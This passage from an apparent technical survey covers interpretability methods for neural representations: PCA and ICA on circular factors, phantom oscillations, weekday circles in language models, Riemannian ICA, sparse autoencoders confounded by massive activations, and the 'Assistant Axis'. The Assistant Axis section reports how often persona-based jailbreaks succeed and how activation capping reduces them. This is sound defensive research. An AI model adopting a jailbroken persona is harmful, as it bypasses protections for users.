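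ICA can't single out an axis either. Along an axis at angle $\alpha$, the coordinate with variance one is $\sqrt2\cos(\theta - \alpha)$, and its excess kurtosis is $1.5 - 3 = -1.5$ for every $\alpha$. The data are clearly non-Gaussian, but equally so along every axis, because rotating a circle doesn't change it. This doesn't contradict the theorem behind ICA, because the theorem assumes independent factors and here each coordinate determines the other up to sign.

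PCA still finds the right plane, and recovering the angle from it takes one more step. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex*, a neuroscience paper, does this for brain activity that moves around a ring. It projects the activity onto the first two components and defines the phase as

$$\varphi = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{PC2}}{\mathrm{PC1}}\right),$$

with the signs of both coordinates settling which half of the circle the point is in. Choosing other axes in the same plane would only move the zero point of the phase or reverse its direction. The eigenvalue tie therefore does no harm to someone who reads the plane as a whole.

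A linear basis also does well if the data cover only a short arc. If the head turns between −45° and 45°, with every angle equally likely, PC1 is $\sin\theta$ and carries 96% of the variance. It rises steadily with the angle, so it makes a good pose slider. The other 4% lies along $\cos\theta$, which is roughly $1 - \theta^2/2$ and measures how far the head has turned in either direction. Widening the range to ±90° raises the second component's share to 16%. Portraits mostly show people facing the camera, which may partly explain why straight pose directions work so well in face generators.

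### Waves from a smooth progression

The leftover component is the start of a longer series. Let a factor $t$ run from 0 to 1, such as age from youngest to oldest, and let the network store each value as a vector $x(t)$, with the mean subtracted. Write $K(s,t) = x(s)^\top x(t)$ for the similarity of two stored values. The coordinate of the data along the $k$-th principal component is a function $c_k(t)$ that satisfies

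$$\int_0^1 K(s,t)\, c_k(t)\, dt = \lambda_k\, c_k(s).$$

PCA therefore depends only on which values of the factor have similar vectors. If the values form a closed loop and similarity depends only on the distance around it, the solutions are exact sine and cosine waves, in pairs with equal eigenvalues. For an open progression in which similarity fades smoothly with distance, they are usually close to

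$$c_k(t) \propto \cos(\pi k t), \qquad k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

The first component is half a wave, running from one end of the progression to the other. The second is a full wave, high at both ends and low in the middle, and each later component adds another half wave. Since $\cos 2\pi t = 2\cos^2 \pi t - 1$, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Statisticians call this arch the horseshoe effect. In the example of age, an annotator might well label the second component "middle-aged" and count it as a separate factor, although it adds no information to the first.

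This pattern can appear without any meaningful factor. A long random walk in a space of many dimensions gives exactly these cosines, and the $k$th component explains a share $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ of the variance. The first four components therefore explain about 61%, 15%, 7% and 4%. An analyst who saw a smooth trend with 61% of the variance would probably take it for a discovery, even though a random walk can produce it.

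Shinn's 2023 paper *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* gave the problem its current name in neuroscience. Dyer and Kording's 2023 commentary on it, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, explains that PCA finds an efficient basis, and that slow waves are an efficient basis for anything that changes smoothly. Very different datasets can therefore have similar components. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) lists noise, smoothness over time or space, and small misalignments between observations as possible causes of phantom oscillations.

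The effect of misalignment follows from a short calculation in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*. Suppose every neuron $i$ responds with the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, scaled by $a_i$, but with a small time shift $\tau_i$. Then

$$y_i(t) = a_i\, z(t + \tau_i) \approx a_i\, z(t) + a_i \tau_i\, z'(t).$$

The shifts add a second component to what would otherwise be just one. It follows the derivative $z'(t)$, which rises and then falls. In recordings from a memory task, the paper found components resembling the first and second derivatives of the leading one, and concluded that they were probably artefacts of pooling neurons from separate sessions. Units in a network that respond to the same feature at slightly different positions in an image or a text could presumably cause the same pattern.

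Phantom oscillations can be recognised because each component has its own frequency and lower frequencies carry more variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* used this pattern to check a network trained on nuclear physics data. The first two components of the network's vectors for proton numbers included a split between even and odd numbers. This split alternates at every step, which is the highest possible frequency, so smoothness alone would put it among the last components.

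Another check is to build comparison data that are equally smooth but have no shared structure. *Data-driven denoising in spinal cord fMRI with principal component analysis* describes a suitable procedure, which it used to decide how many components to keep. The procedure randomizes the phases of each measured series but keeps its power spectrum (the strength of each frequency), then runs PCA on 500 of these surrogate datasets. If the surrogates give the same waves with as much variance as the real data, the waves are not evidence of anything beyond smoothness.

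A third option is to look for the same pattern in a separate measurement. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applied PCA to the behaviour of small transformers at successive points in training. The curves had turning points of the kind that random walks also produce, and the paper treats one trend as meaningful only because it also appeared in the models' loss on unfamiliar data. Such turning points can still be meaningful. In a forum discussion of *the purposeful drunkard*, a post about PCA on random walks, one commenter notes that if a process develops in stages, the extreme of PC2 tends to fall at the midpoint of its development.

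The waves describe a real curve, so it is a mistake to treat each one as a separate factor. The model may not use the curve, though. Hanna and others found that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, arranges the numbers from 0 to 100 in a U shape, much like the arch above, but that the arrangement did not affect the model's answers.

### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched language models for features that need more than one dimension. A plane can also hold two separate one-dimensional features, so they called a two-dimensional feature irreducible only if no rotation can split it into two independent coordinates, as a location can be split into latitude and longitude. It also cannot consist of features that never occur together, such as separate directions for different breeds of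 dog. Real data meet these conditions only approximately, so the researchers scored how close each feature comes to meeting them.

"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" groups sparse autoencoder features that have similar directions, then rebuilds the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three of the 1,000 groups showed days of the week, months of the year, and years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. These groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the irreducibility scores, which measure how poorly a group splits into simpler, lower-dimensional features. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components because the first measured how strongly the whole feature was present, so a search restricted to the first component would have missed them.

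To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

The intervention had three steps:

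1. Take the activations at the word for the day, reduce them to five principal components, and fit a linear map from these to the points $\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$, where $\alpha$ is the number of the day.
2. In a new prompt, replace the activation's position on this circle with the position of another day.
3. Set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts, so that no other trace of the original day can interfere.

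In the early layers, this moved the answer towards the one for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the layer's entire activation. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components. The researchers also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and found that the angle determined which day the model treated as the input.

A circle that a sparse autoencoder found without labels did nearly as well as the fitted one. At layer 8 of Mistral, the autoencoder's plane changed the average difference between the two answers' scores to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the fitted plane (lower means a stronger effect). When the researchers used the same planes two layers earlier, the fitted plane had almost no effect, at 0.03, while the autoencoder's plane still reached −2.32. The fitted plane evidently reflected details specific to the layer where it was fitted.

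The experiment shows that the circle is enough for the model to identify the starting day. It does not show how the model then adds two days, or whether other parts of the activation would identify the starting day if the circle were missing. Feucht and others (2026) later examined the addition and concluded that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for the computation.

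Curves also appear when a model has to count. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to add up their lengths. It represents the running character count on a curve in a low-dimensional space. Families of sparse features each cover a stretch of the curve, much as place cells in the brain each respond to one location. Attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, then "twist" the curve to estimate the distance to the end of the line.

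The last step is linear again. The model arranges its estimates at right angles, so a straight boundary can separate the cases where it should break the line from those where it shouldn't. For example, if one axis held the space remaining and a perpendicular axis held the length of the next word, the boundary for the rule "break if the word is longer than the space" would be a straight line across the plane. Gurnee and colleagues confirmed their account with interventions, and found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt the count. Linear and curved descriptions can therefore each be right about different stages of the same computation.

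### A ring, or seven separate points?

A count can take many values, but there are only seven days, so the circle could be either a continuous ring or just seven separate points. On a continuous ring, a point between Monday and Tuesday would mean something. Engels and colleagues found some support for the ring in Mistral, where "very early on Tuesday" shifted the representation towards Monday and "very late on Tuesday" shifted it towards Wednesday.

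Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea further on three models and favoured the seven points. They averaged the activations for each day and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. In the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, they then moved an activation at layer 2 around the curve in equal steps and recorded the response at layer 28 and in the output. The response changed little near each day and rapidly in between.

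They also measured the size of the Jacobian from layer 2 to layer 28, which shows how strongly a small push in any direction at layer 2 affects layer 28. The size had seven minima, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. Earlier research had found that activations from ordinary inputs tend to lie in such insensitive regions. In another 2026 study, Wurgaft and others reported smooth changes around the ring, but they intervened at layer 28, close to the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this leaves later layers too little opportunity to sharpen the differences between days.

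If the gaps between days on the ring have a meaning, the representations of some inputs should fall in them, and time of day is the obvious candidate. Changing the time in prompts such as "It was 3 pm on Monday" moved the representation mainly along PC1, at 88° to the plane of the ring. Within the plane, it shifted the representation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

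The researchers got a clearer answer by intervening on the model. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and computed the model's expected hour. Moving halfway to the next day along the ring changed that hour by less than 0.02 hours. They then took a step of the same length along the difference between "late" and "early", after removing the part of that difference that lay in the ring's plane. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the step's sign. Anyone who mistook the ring for a clock would therefore overlook a straight direction that does encode the time.

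Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either. As prompts went from "always on Monday" to an even split between two days, the representation moved straight from one day's position towards the centre of the ring, not around it, and its distance from the centre fell by 21% to 27%. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, representations of the same day looked widely scattered at first, but most of the scatter came from context that moved all seven days together. Removing this shared shift reduced the scatter from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius and left seven distinct clusters.

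The evidence on sensitivity is weaker than the rest. Part of the sevenfold pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names themselves, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how reliably low sensitivity identifies ordinary activations. The time-of-day intervention does not depend on low sensitivity being a reliable sign. Days are also an unusually discrete concept, and the paper leaves continuous ones such as colour for later work, so its result for days may not apply to the character count in Claude.

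### Directions that change from place to place

One way to handle curved factors is to let the direction of an edit depend on the starting point. The Jacobian methods for image generators do this by computing new directions at each latent code. But these directions describe small steps, and the methods don't determine how to join the steps into a longer path.

*WarpedGANSpace* (2021), by Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras, learns whole paths through a GAN's latent space. It gives each path a smooth function $f$, built from a sum of Gaussian-shaped bumps, and moves the latent code along the function's gradient:

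$$z \;\leftarrow\; z + \varepsilon\, \frac{\nabla f(z)}{\lVert \nabla f(z) \rVert}.$$

The gradient points in different directions at different places, so the path can bend. Training uses a second network to tell the edits apart, as in Voynov and Babenko's method, so the paths aren't guaranteed to be interpretable. Each small step along the gradient increases $f$, so a path also can't return to its starting point. It could follow only part of the circle in the first example.

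### Riemannian ICA

*Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (Cunningham, 2026) develops a local theory starting from ICA. Ordinary ICA and its nonlinear versions assume that a single invertible map relates the factors to the data everywhere. Many pretrained encoders are not invertible, so the theory behind these methods does not apply to them. Riemannian ICA (RICA) requires only coordinates around one chosen data point $x_0$ and a map that is invertible in a neighbourhood of that point.

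The method takes as input the probability density of the data and a Riemannian metric, a matrix $g(x)$ at every point $x$ that fixes the length of small steps there. For an encoder $h$ with Jacobian $J_h$, a natural choice is $g = J_h^\top J_h$, which measures a step in the data by how far it moves the encoder's output. Geodesics, the shortest paths under the metric, replace straight lines.

To give a nearby point $x$ its coordinates, RICA finds the geodesic from $x_0$ to $x$ and records its starting direction and length as a vector, written $\log_{x_0}(x)$. It then expresses the vector in a set of axes, the columns of a matrix $J$:

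$$s = J^{-1} \log_{x_0}(x), \qquad J^\top g(x_0)\, J = I.$$

The second condition makes the axes perpendicular and of length one under the metric, but leaves their rotation free. If the coordinates are independent, the mixed second derivatives of the log density vanish, as in the proof for linear ICA. RICA therefore chooses the rotation that makes

$$J^\top \mathcal{D}\, J \;\text{ diagonal}, \qquad \mathcal{D} = \nabla^2 \log \rho - \tfrac{1}{3}\,\mathrm{Ric},$$

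at the base point. Here $\rho$ is the density relative to the metric's own measure of volume, $\nabla^2$ takes second derivatives in a way that allows for the curved geometry, and $\mathrm{Ric}$ is the Ricci curvature, which corrects for the way volume changes near $x_0$. Cunningham calls $\mathcal{D}$ the disentanglement tensor. Finding $J$ is an eigenvalue problem, and the axes are unique up to order and sign if no eigenvalues tie.

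If the data are Gaussian with covariance $C$ and the metric is Euclidean, then $\mathcal{D} = -C^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvectors as $C$, so RICA returns the principal components at every point. Like PCA, RICA has trouble with factor directions that are not perpendicular, unless the metric makes them so. A good result therefore depends heavily on the metric, and hence on the encoder that supplies it.

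Unlike PCA, RICA can use the angle itself as the coordinate on the circle, because the geodesic from a base point runs along the circle. The local condition matters here too, because the point opposite the base point can be reached either way round. The coordinate is therefore unambiguous only up to 180°, a limit known as the injectivity radius.

Cunningham tested whether methods could recover known factors on four kinds of space, including a sphere and a flat torus, with 32 factors in three of them and 36 in the other. The score was the average correlation between each true factor and its recovered version. RICA scored 1.00 in every case, whichever coordinates described the data. Ordinary ICA scored 0.99 given 32 angles directly but 0.54 given their sines and cosines, which is the circle example on a larger scale. On a space of matrices, its score dropped from 0.99 to 0.38 after a similar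 change of coordinates. A nonlinear ICA model scored between 0.35 and 0.90.

These tests confirm the mathematics more than the usefulness of the method. The data came from the model that RICA assumes, and RICA used the correct metric and density, which nobody has for photographs or text. It failed when the samples spread beyond the injectivity radius or when the eigenvalues were very close together, although ordinary ICA deteriorated sooner. For a real encoder, the calculation requires third derivatives of the network and an exact formula for the data's density. Cunningham considers this too computationally expensive for typical pretrained models and didn't attempt it.

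A diagonal matrix is also weak evidence of independent factors. Linear algebra guarantees that a suitable $J$ exists at every point for any data, so RICA always returns a set of axes. Independence implies the diagonal form, but the converse is false because the condition covers only second derivatives at one point.

### Naming and checking a curved coordinate

A straight direction is a single vector that anyone can add to any activation, and it needs only one label. A curved coordinate needs a rule for every place it passes through, and a label that fits one stretch may not fit the next. Local methods also require matching axes between places. RICA's axes have no fixed order or sign, so someone has to work out which axis at one image corresponds to the "third factor" at another before naming either. Cunningham does not claim that RICA gives a global interpretation, and suggests building one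 from local results as future work.

More flexible methods can also find structure that isn't there. Dyer and Kording give examples of both the benefit and the risk. In one dataset, the points trace the outline of a dinosaur and so lie along a single curve, which PCA misses and a nonlinear method such as isomap could find. But jPCA, a method designed to find rotations in brain recordings, has found rotations in data that contain none. The percentile construction for nonlinear ICA is the extreme case. A sufficiently flexible map can produce independent coordinates from almost any data, and a model may use none of them.

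The data support the order of the days on the weekday curve, but not the curve's shape between them. Gupta and colleagues checked that the shortest closed route through the seven averages visits the days in calendar order. Seven points have 360 possible circular orders, so the right one is unlikely to come up by chance, and the arrangement must reflect something the model learned. But the stretches between the days came from the fitting procedure, which can draw a smooth curve through any seven points.

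## What do linear bases show inside language models?

Linear bases provide usable directions inside language models, but the direction with the most variance often doesn't correspond to a concept. The first PCA axis is meaningful mainly when researchers choose inputs that differ in the property they want to study. The usual alternative, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), describes activations much more accurately than PCA does with the same number of coefficients, but many of the directions it learns change from one training run to the next.

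### More features than dimensions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space. A weak version says only that some concepts have such directions. SAEs rely on a stronger version, in which almost the whole activation is a sum of a few features:

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i \ge 0$ is the feature's strength at the current token. A feature might be "this text is in French". For any one token, nearly all the $f_i$ are zero.

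The number of features $m$ can exceed the number of dimensions $n$. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the superposition hypothesis, that networks store far more features than they have neurons by giving them overlapping directions. An orthogonal basis has only $n$ axes, so it cannot give each feature its own coordinate when $m > n$.

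Three features can share a plane, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers the feature at its correct strength. If the first two are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right features are recovered but at half their strength. If all three are present, they cancel and the activation is zero. The scheme therefore works only if few features occur at once.

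PCA can't recover these directions. If the three features occur equally often and one at a time, the covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity, so PCA returns two arbitrary axes for three features.

Overlapping features interfere with each other less in a larger space. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.04, so one feature barely changes the value measured along another's direction. The interference adds up when many features are present. Together, 64 random features of equal strength typically change the value measured for any other feature by about 0.3 of that strength.

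### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE learns the feature directions from a large collection of activations. He and colleagues give its two steps as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder computes the feature strengths $f(x)$, and the function $\sigma$ sets many of them to zero. The decoder adds up the corresponding columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which are the learned directions. In its basic form, training minimises

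$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalises it. Other versions limit the number of active features more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest strengths for each token, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and zeroes any strength below it.

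PCA compresses every token with the same few orthogonal directions. An SAE can have many times more directions than the space has dimensions, and can use a different handful for each token. In the example of three features in a plane, an SAE with three columns could learn all three directions. However, SAE training has no exact solution like PCA's, so different random starts can lead to different dictionaries. The features also have no natural order, so researchers need some other way to decide which ones to examine.

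### When PC1 is not a concept

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how much variance it explains, and rank its features by how much the model's performance drops without them. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a few enormous activations can make both measures badly misleading. They studied ten language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, mostly at the middle layer. At that layer, the first principal component carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

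Early layers add unusually large values to a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token of the text. Other tokens then attend heavily to these "attention sinks". The large values can dominate PCA even if they occur at very few tokens. Suppose 1% of activations have a value of 3,000 along some direction and the rest have zero. The variance along that direction is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 3{,}000^2$, or about 89,000. If the variance along all other directions totals 10,000, this direction accounts for about 90% of the total variance.

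Several of Delisle and Tan's tests indicate that PC1 carries little information about the text's meaning. In Pythia-1.4B, the coordinate along PC1 correlates with the length of the activation vector at above 0.999. On four text-classification tasks, including sentiment and news topic, classifiers that used only PC1 averaged 38% to 40% accuracy, close to chance. Removing PC1 from the full activation changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

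The models' predictions still depend on PC1. Replacing its coordinate with the average value raised Llama-3.1-8B's prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61 and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 2.58 to 8.44, while doing the same to random directions made almost no difference. In Llama, replacing the coordinate with the average for each token position brought the loss back to 2.60, so the model apparently uses little information from this direction beyond the token's position. In Qwen, the same replacement left the loss at 4.44.

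Leaving out the first token position stops the first principal component (PC1) from dominating the variance in some models but not others. It cut PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, but its share in Qwen stayed at 99.7%. PC1's share also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, it is 5% at the input, 93% in the middle, and 6% after the final normalisation. PC1 can dominate in image models too. In DINOv2, it carried 96% of the variance in the activations for image patches.

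### The most important features change with every run

Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs, usually five, on the same activations from each model, with different random seeds. For GPT-2, each SAE had 3,072 features and used at most 64 per token. They ranked the features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each feature to zero, and counted a feature as recurring if another SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

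GPT-2's most important features were less reproducible than the rest. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, whereas about 27 would be expected to have no match if the 50 were chosen at random. The effect was similarly strong in three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B. But in the two Gemma models, where PC1 carried the least variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 had a match.

The instability arises because an SAE can build PC1 in infinitely many ways. Let $v$ be the direction of PC1 and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. An activation $a v$, with $a > 0$, equals the sum of two features:

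$$a v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-), \qquad d_\pm = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u.$$

The parts along $u$ cancel, so the reconstruction is perfect for any $u$ and any angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees. A TopK SAE limits how many features it uses but not how strong they are, so it doesn't favor any one solution. Each run produces a different set of partly aligned features, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. Each model had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the features in use.

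This also explains why the tiles look so important. At $\theta = 60°$, each of the two features has strength $a$, and their components along $u$, which is perpendicular to PC1, cancel. Removing one feature therefore leaves an error of $0.87a$ along $u$. Since $a$ is very large at the affected tokens, this error can overwhelm whatever the model represents along $u$. Delisle and Tan tested the explanation by removing only the part of each top feature perpendicular to PC1. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage, so a tile ranks high mostly because removing it breaks the cancellation.

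A penalty on the feature strengths makes the top features more stable. In the example above, the two strengths add up to $a/\cos\theta$, which is smallest when both features point exactly along PC1. Adding such a penalty to GPT-2's SAE raised the share of recurring top features from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction. But 73% of the top 50 were still partly aligned with PC1, so a feature can be reproducible without being a separate concept.

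The figure of 47 out of 50 also depends on the test. Setting a feature to zero can put the model in an unusual state. Delisle and Tan repeated the ranking on GPT-2, this time replacing each active feature's strength with another value it commonly takes, and 83% of the top 50 recurred without any correction. In Pythia-1.4B, the same change raised the share only to 27.5%, so the use of zeros does not fully explain the problem.

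### What "99.96% explained" can hide

If PC1 carries nearly all the variance, an SAE can get an excellent score by reconstructing PC1 and little else. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance, and let $U$ be the fraction of variance that the SAE leaves unexplained. Squared errors along PC1 and perpendicular to it add up, so

$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1\, U_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\, U_{\text{rest}}.$$

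SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. Dividing by $1 - w_1$ gives

$$U_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{U_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}.$$

The reported score therefore understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of $1/(1 - w_1)$. For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 0.99888 and the factor is about 890. The SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance, but the 0.037% it misses is 33% of the variance outside PC1. The factor is about 32 for GPT-2 and 3.3 for Gemma-2-9B.

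The problem might explain one of He and colleagues' results. In their SAEs on Qwen3-1.7B, the number of active features had little effect on the variance explained, but more active features generally preserved the model's performance better. If PC1 dominates those activations, reconstructing everything else better would hardly raise the variance explained.

Delisle and Tan checked several public collections of SAEs and found almost no score inflation in most SAEs from Google's Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 collection. OpenAI's SAEs, for example, rescale every activation to the same length before encoding it, which stops a few long vectors from dominating. In Gemma Scope 2, however, errors outside PC1 were typically about twice the reported figure. In Qwen Scope, they were typically about 99 times the reported figure when the test included extreme activations. Qwen Scope's makers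 had excluded such activations from training, and when Delisle and Tan also excluded them from the test, the ratio fell to about 1.03 at the early and middle layers.

### Removing PC1 first

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan subtract PC1 from each activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add PC1 back before passing the result to the language model. In the eight models with unstable top features, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–47.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% for Qwen but by less than 5% for the other models. Removing more components helped little more. In Pythia-160M, 4% of the top 50 recurred with no components removed, 86% with one and 84% with fifty.

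Leaving features aligned with PC1 out of the ranking can give most of the benefit without retraining an existing SAE. This excluded at most 4% of features, and between 77.5% and 96% of the new top 50 recurred.

SAEs and PCA can be compared fairly once PC1 is excluded. The table shows the percentage of variance outside PC1 that each method leaves unexplained using 64 coefficients per token. "Fixed" PCA uses the 64 components after PC1 for every token, while "adaptive" PCA picks the 64 components with the largest coefficients for each token.

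| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE | SAE with PC1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54 | 36 | 14 | 14 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 74 | 64 | 28 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69 | 59 | 25 | 23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59 | 47 | 32 | 21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52 | 44 | 21 | 21 |

Choosing different components for each token helps PCA, but the SAE still does much better. The SAE's directions need not be orthogonal, and there are four times as many of them as the activation has dimensions. We would expect this result if models store more features than they have dimensions, but it isn't proof, because a large dictionary can approximate many kinds of data well even if its entries don't correspond to separate concepts. The SAEs also leave a fifth or more of the variance unexplained in most of these models. Some of that variance may be hard to describe with a few straight directions, as the circles for days and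 months are.

### The Assistant Axis

PCA can give a much more useful first component if researchers apply it to a planned set of contrasts instead of ordinary text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used it to study the personas that chatbots adopt. They worked with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They wrote a list of 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and pirate, with the help of another AI model. Each role had five prompts telling the model to play it.
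2. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role.
3. Another model judged whether each response fully expressed the role, partly expressed it or didn't express it at all.
4. For the full and partial responses separately, they averaged the middle-layer activations over all response tokens, which gave up to two vectors per role.
5. They subtracted the average of these vectors and applied PCA to the 377 to 463 that remained.

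Between 4 and 19 principal components explained 70% of the variance, depending on the model. The first component (PC1) had roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant at one end, and bard, ghost and bohemian at the other. The roles lined up along PC1 in nearly the same way in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Later components were less similar across models. Qwen and Llama had similar second components, apparently running from collective beings such as a hive to individuals such as a teenager, but Gemma's was different.

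Lu and colleagues then located each model's default assistant persona, which they had not included in the PCA. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles on each component, it was 0.03 from the nearer end of PC1, compared with 0.27 to 0.50 for the other nine leading components. They concluded that PC1 roughly measures how similar a persona is to the default assistant.

For their main experiments, however, Lu and colleagues used a simpler direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. It is the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for the fully played roles. At the middle layer, its cosine with PC1 was above 0.71 in every model. That is a close match in a space with thousands of dimensions, though the two directions could still be up to about 45 degrees apart. They were equally effective for the paper's interventions. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference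 of averages for other models because PC1 may not always correspond to the assistant persona.

Pushing activations along the axis, away from the assistant end, made models told to act as a lawyer or a debugger more likely to describe themselves as that character instead of as an AI. Qwen invented birthplaces and years of experience. Strong pushes made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style. Pushing activations towards the assistant end reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks, which succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without this change.

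The models also drifted along the axis without any intervention. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or asked the model to reflect on its own nature. To limit such drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value $\tau$ for the activation's position on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(v^\top h - \tau,\ 0).$$

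If $v$ has length one, $\tau$ is 5 and the current value is 2, the formula adds $3v$ and raises the value to 5. If the value is already above 5, nothing changes. Applying the formula at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four ability tests. The researchers chose these settings after comparing many layer ranges and thresholds on the same kinds of test, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller for new jailbreaks.

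The axis does not measure harmfulness itself. After a model played a role, its position on the axis correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often it answered a harmful request. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Why the choice of inputs matters so much

The Assistant Axis and Delisle and Tan's PC1 come from the same kind of calculation on the same kind of activations, but what varies in the data is different. The Assistant Axis uses activations averaged only over the model's responses, which excludes the start of the prompt, where the largest activations usually occur. All the roles also answered the same questions, so subtracting the overall average largely removes the effect of a question's topic, which is roughly the same for each role.

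Averaging over many responses removes much of the variation unrelated to the role. Suppose that a role contributes a variance of 1 along some direction and unrelated details contribute 100. PCA on single responses would barely detect the role. If the details are independent, averaging over 1,200 responses reduces their variance to about 0.08, so most of the remaining variance comes from the role. But Lu and colleagues kept any role with at least ten suitable responses, so some of their vectors may be much noisier.

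PC1 also depends on which roles are in the list. If the list had contained only professions, the main difference might have been between technical and caring jobs. The procedure may also have favoured an assistant direction. The model still identified itself as an AI in the "partial" responses but not in the "full" ones, so including both in the PCA adds a contrast between the assistant and other characters. This contrast may not explain the whole result, because when Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, PC1 again separated assistant-like traits such as "methodical" and "calm" from traits such as "flippant" and "bitter".

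The persona components also explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in the models' responses to real chat messages. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects content and grammar. An analyst interested in deception or medical knowledge would need to collect different contrasts and might find a different first component.

### Directions defined by what the model can say

Researchers can also choose directions by their effect on the model's words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens for this purpose. The lens measures an activation's average causal effect on later outputs across many contexts, according to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026). The representations it finds, called the J-space, are those the model is ready to put into words.

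The idea is easiest to see in a simplified form. If $y$ contains the scores of possible output words and $h$ is an activation, the average Jacobian is

$$\bar{J} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial y}{\partial h}\right].$$

The row for "France" is then a direction in activation space, and moving $h$ along it tends to make the model more likely to output "France". Unlike the Jacobian methods for image generators, averaging gives one direction for all contexts. The average could miss an effect that raises a word's score in some contexts and lowers it in others.

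Anthropic reports that J-space patterns causally affect Claude's performance on reasoning tasks, although they are smaller in magnitude than other representations. PCA on ordinary activations, which orders directions by variance, would tend to rank such patterns low. When "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use the same representation to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

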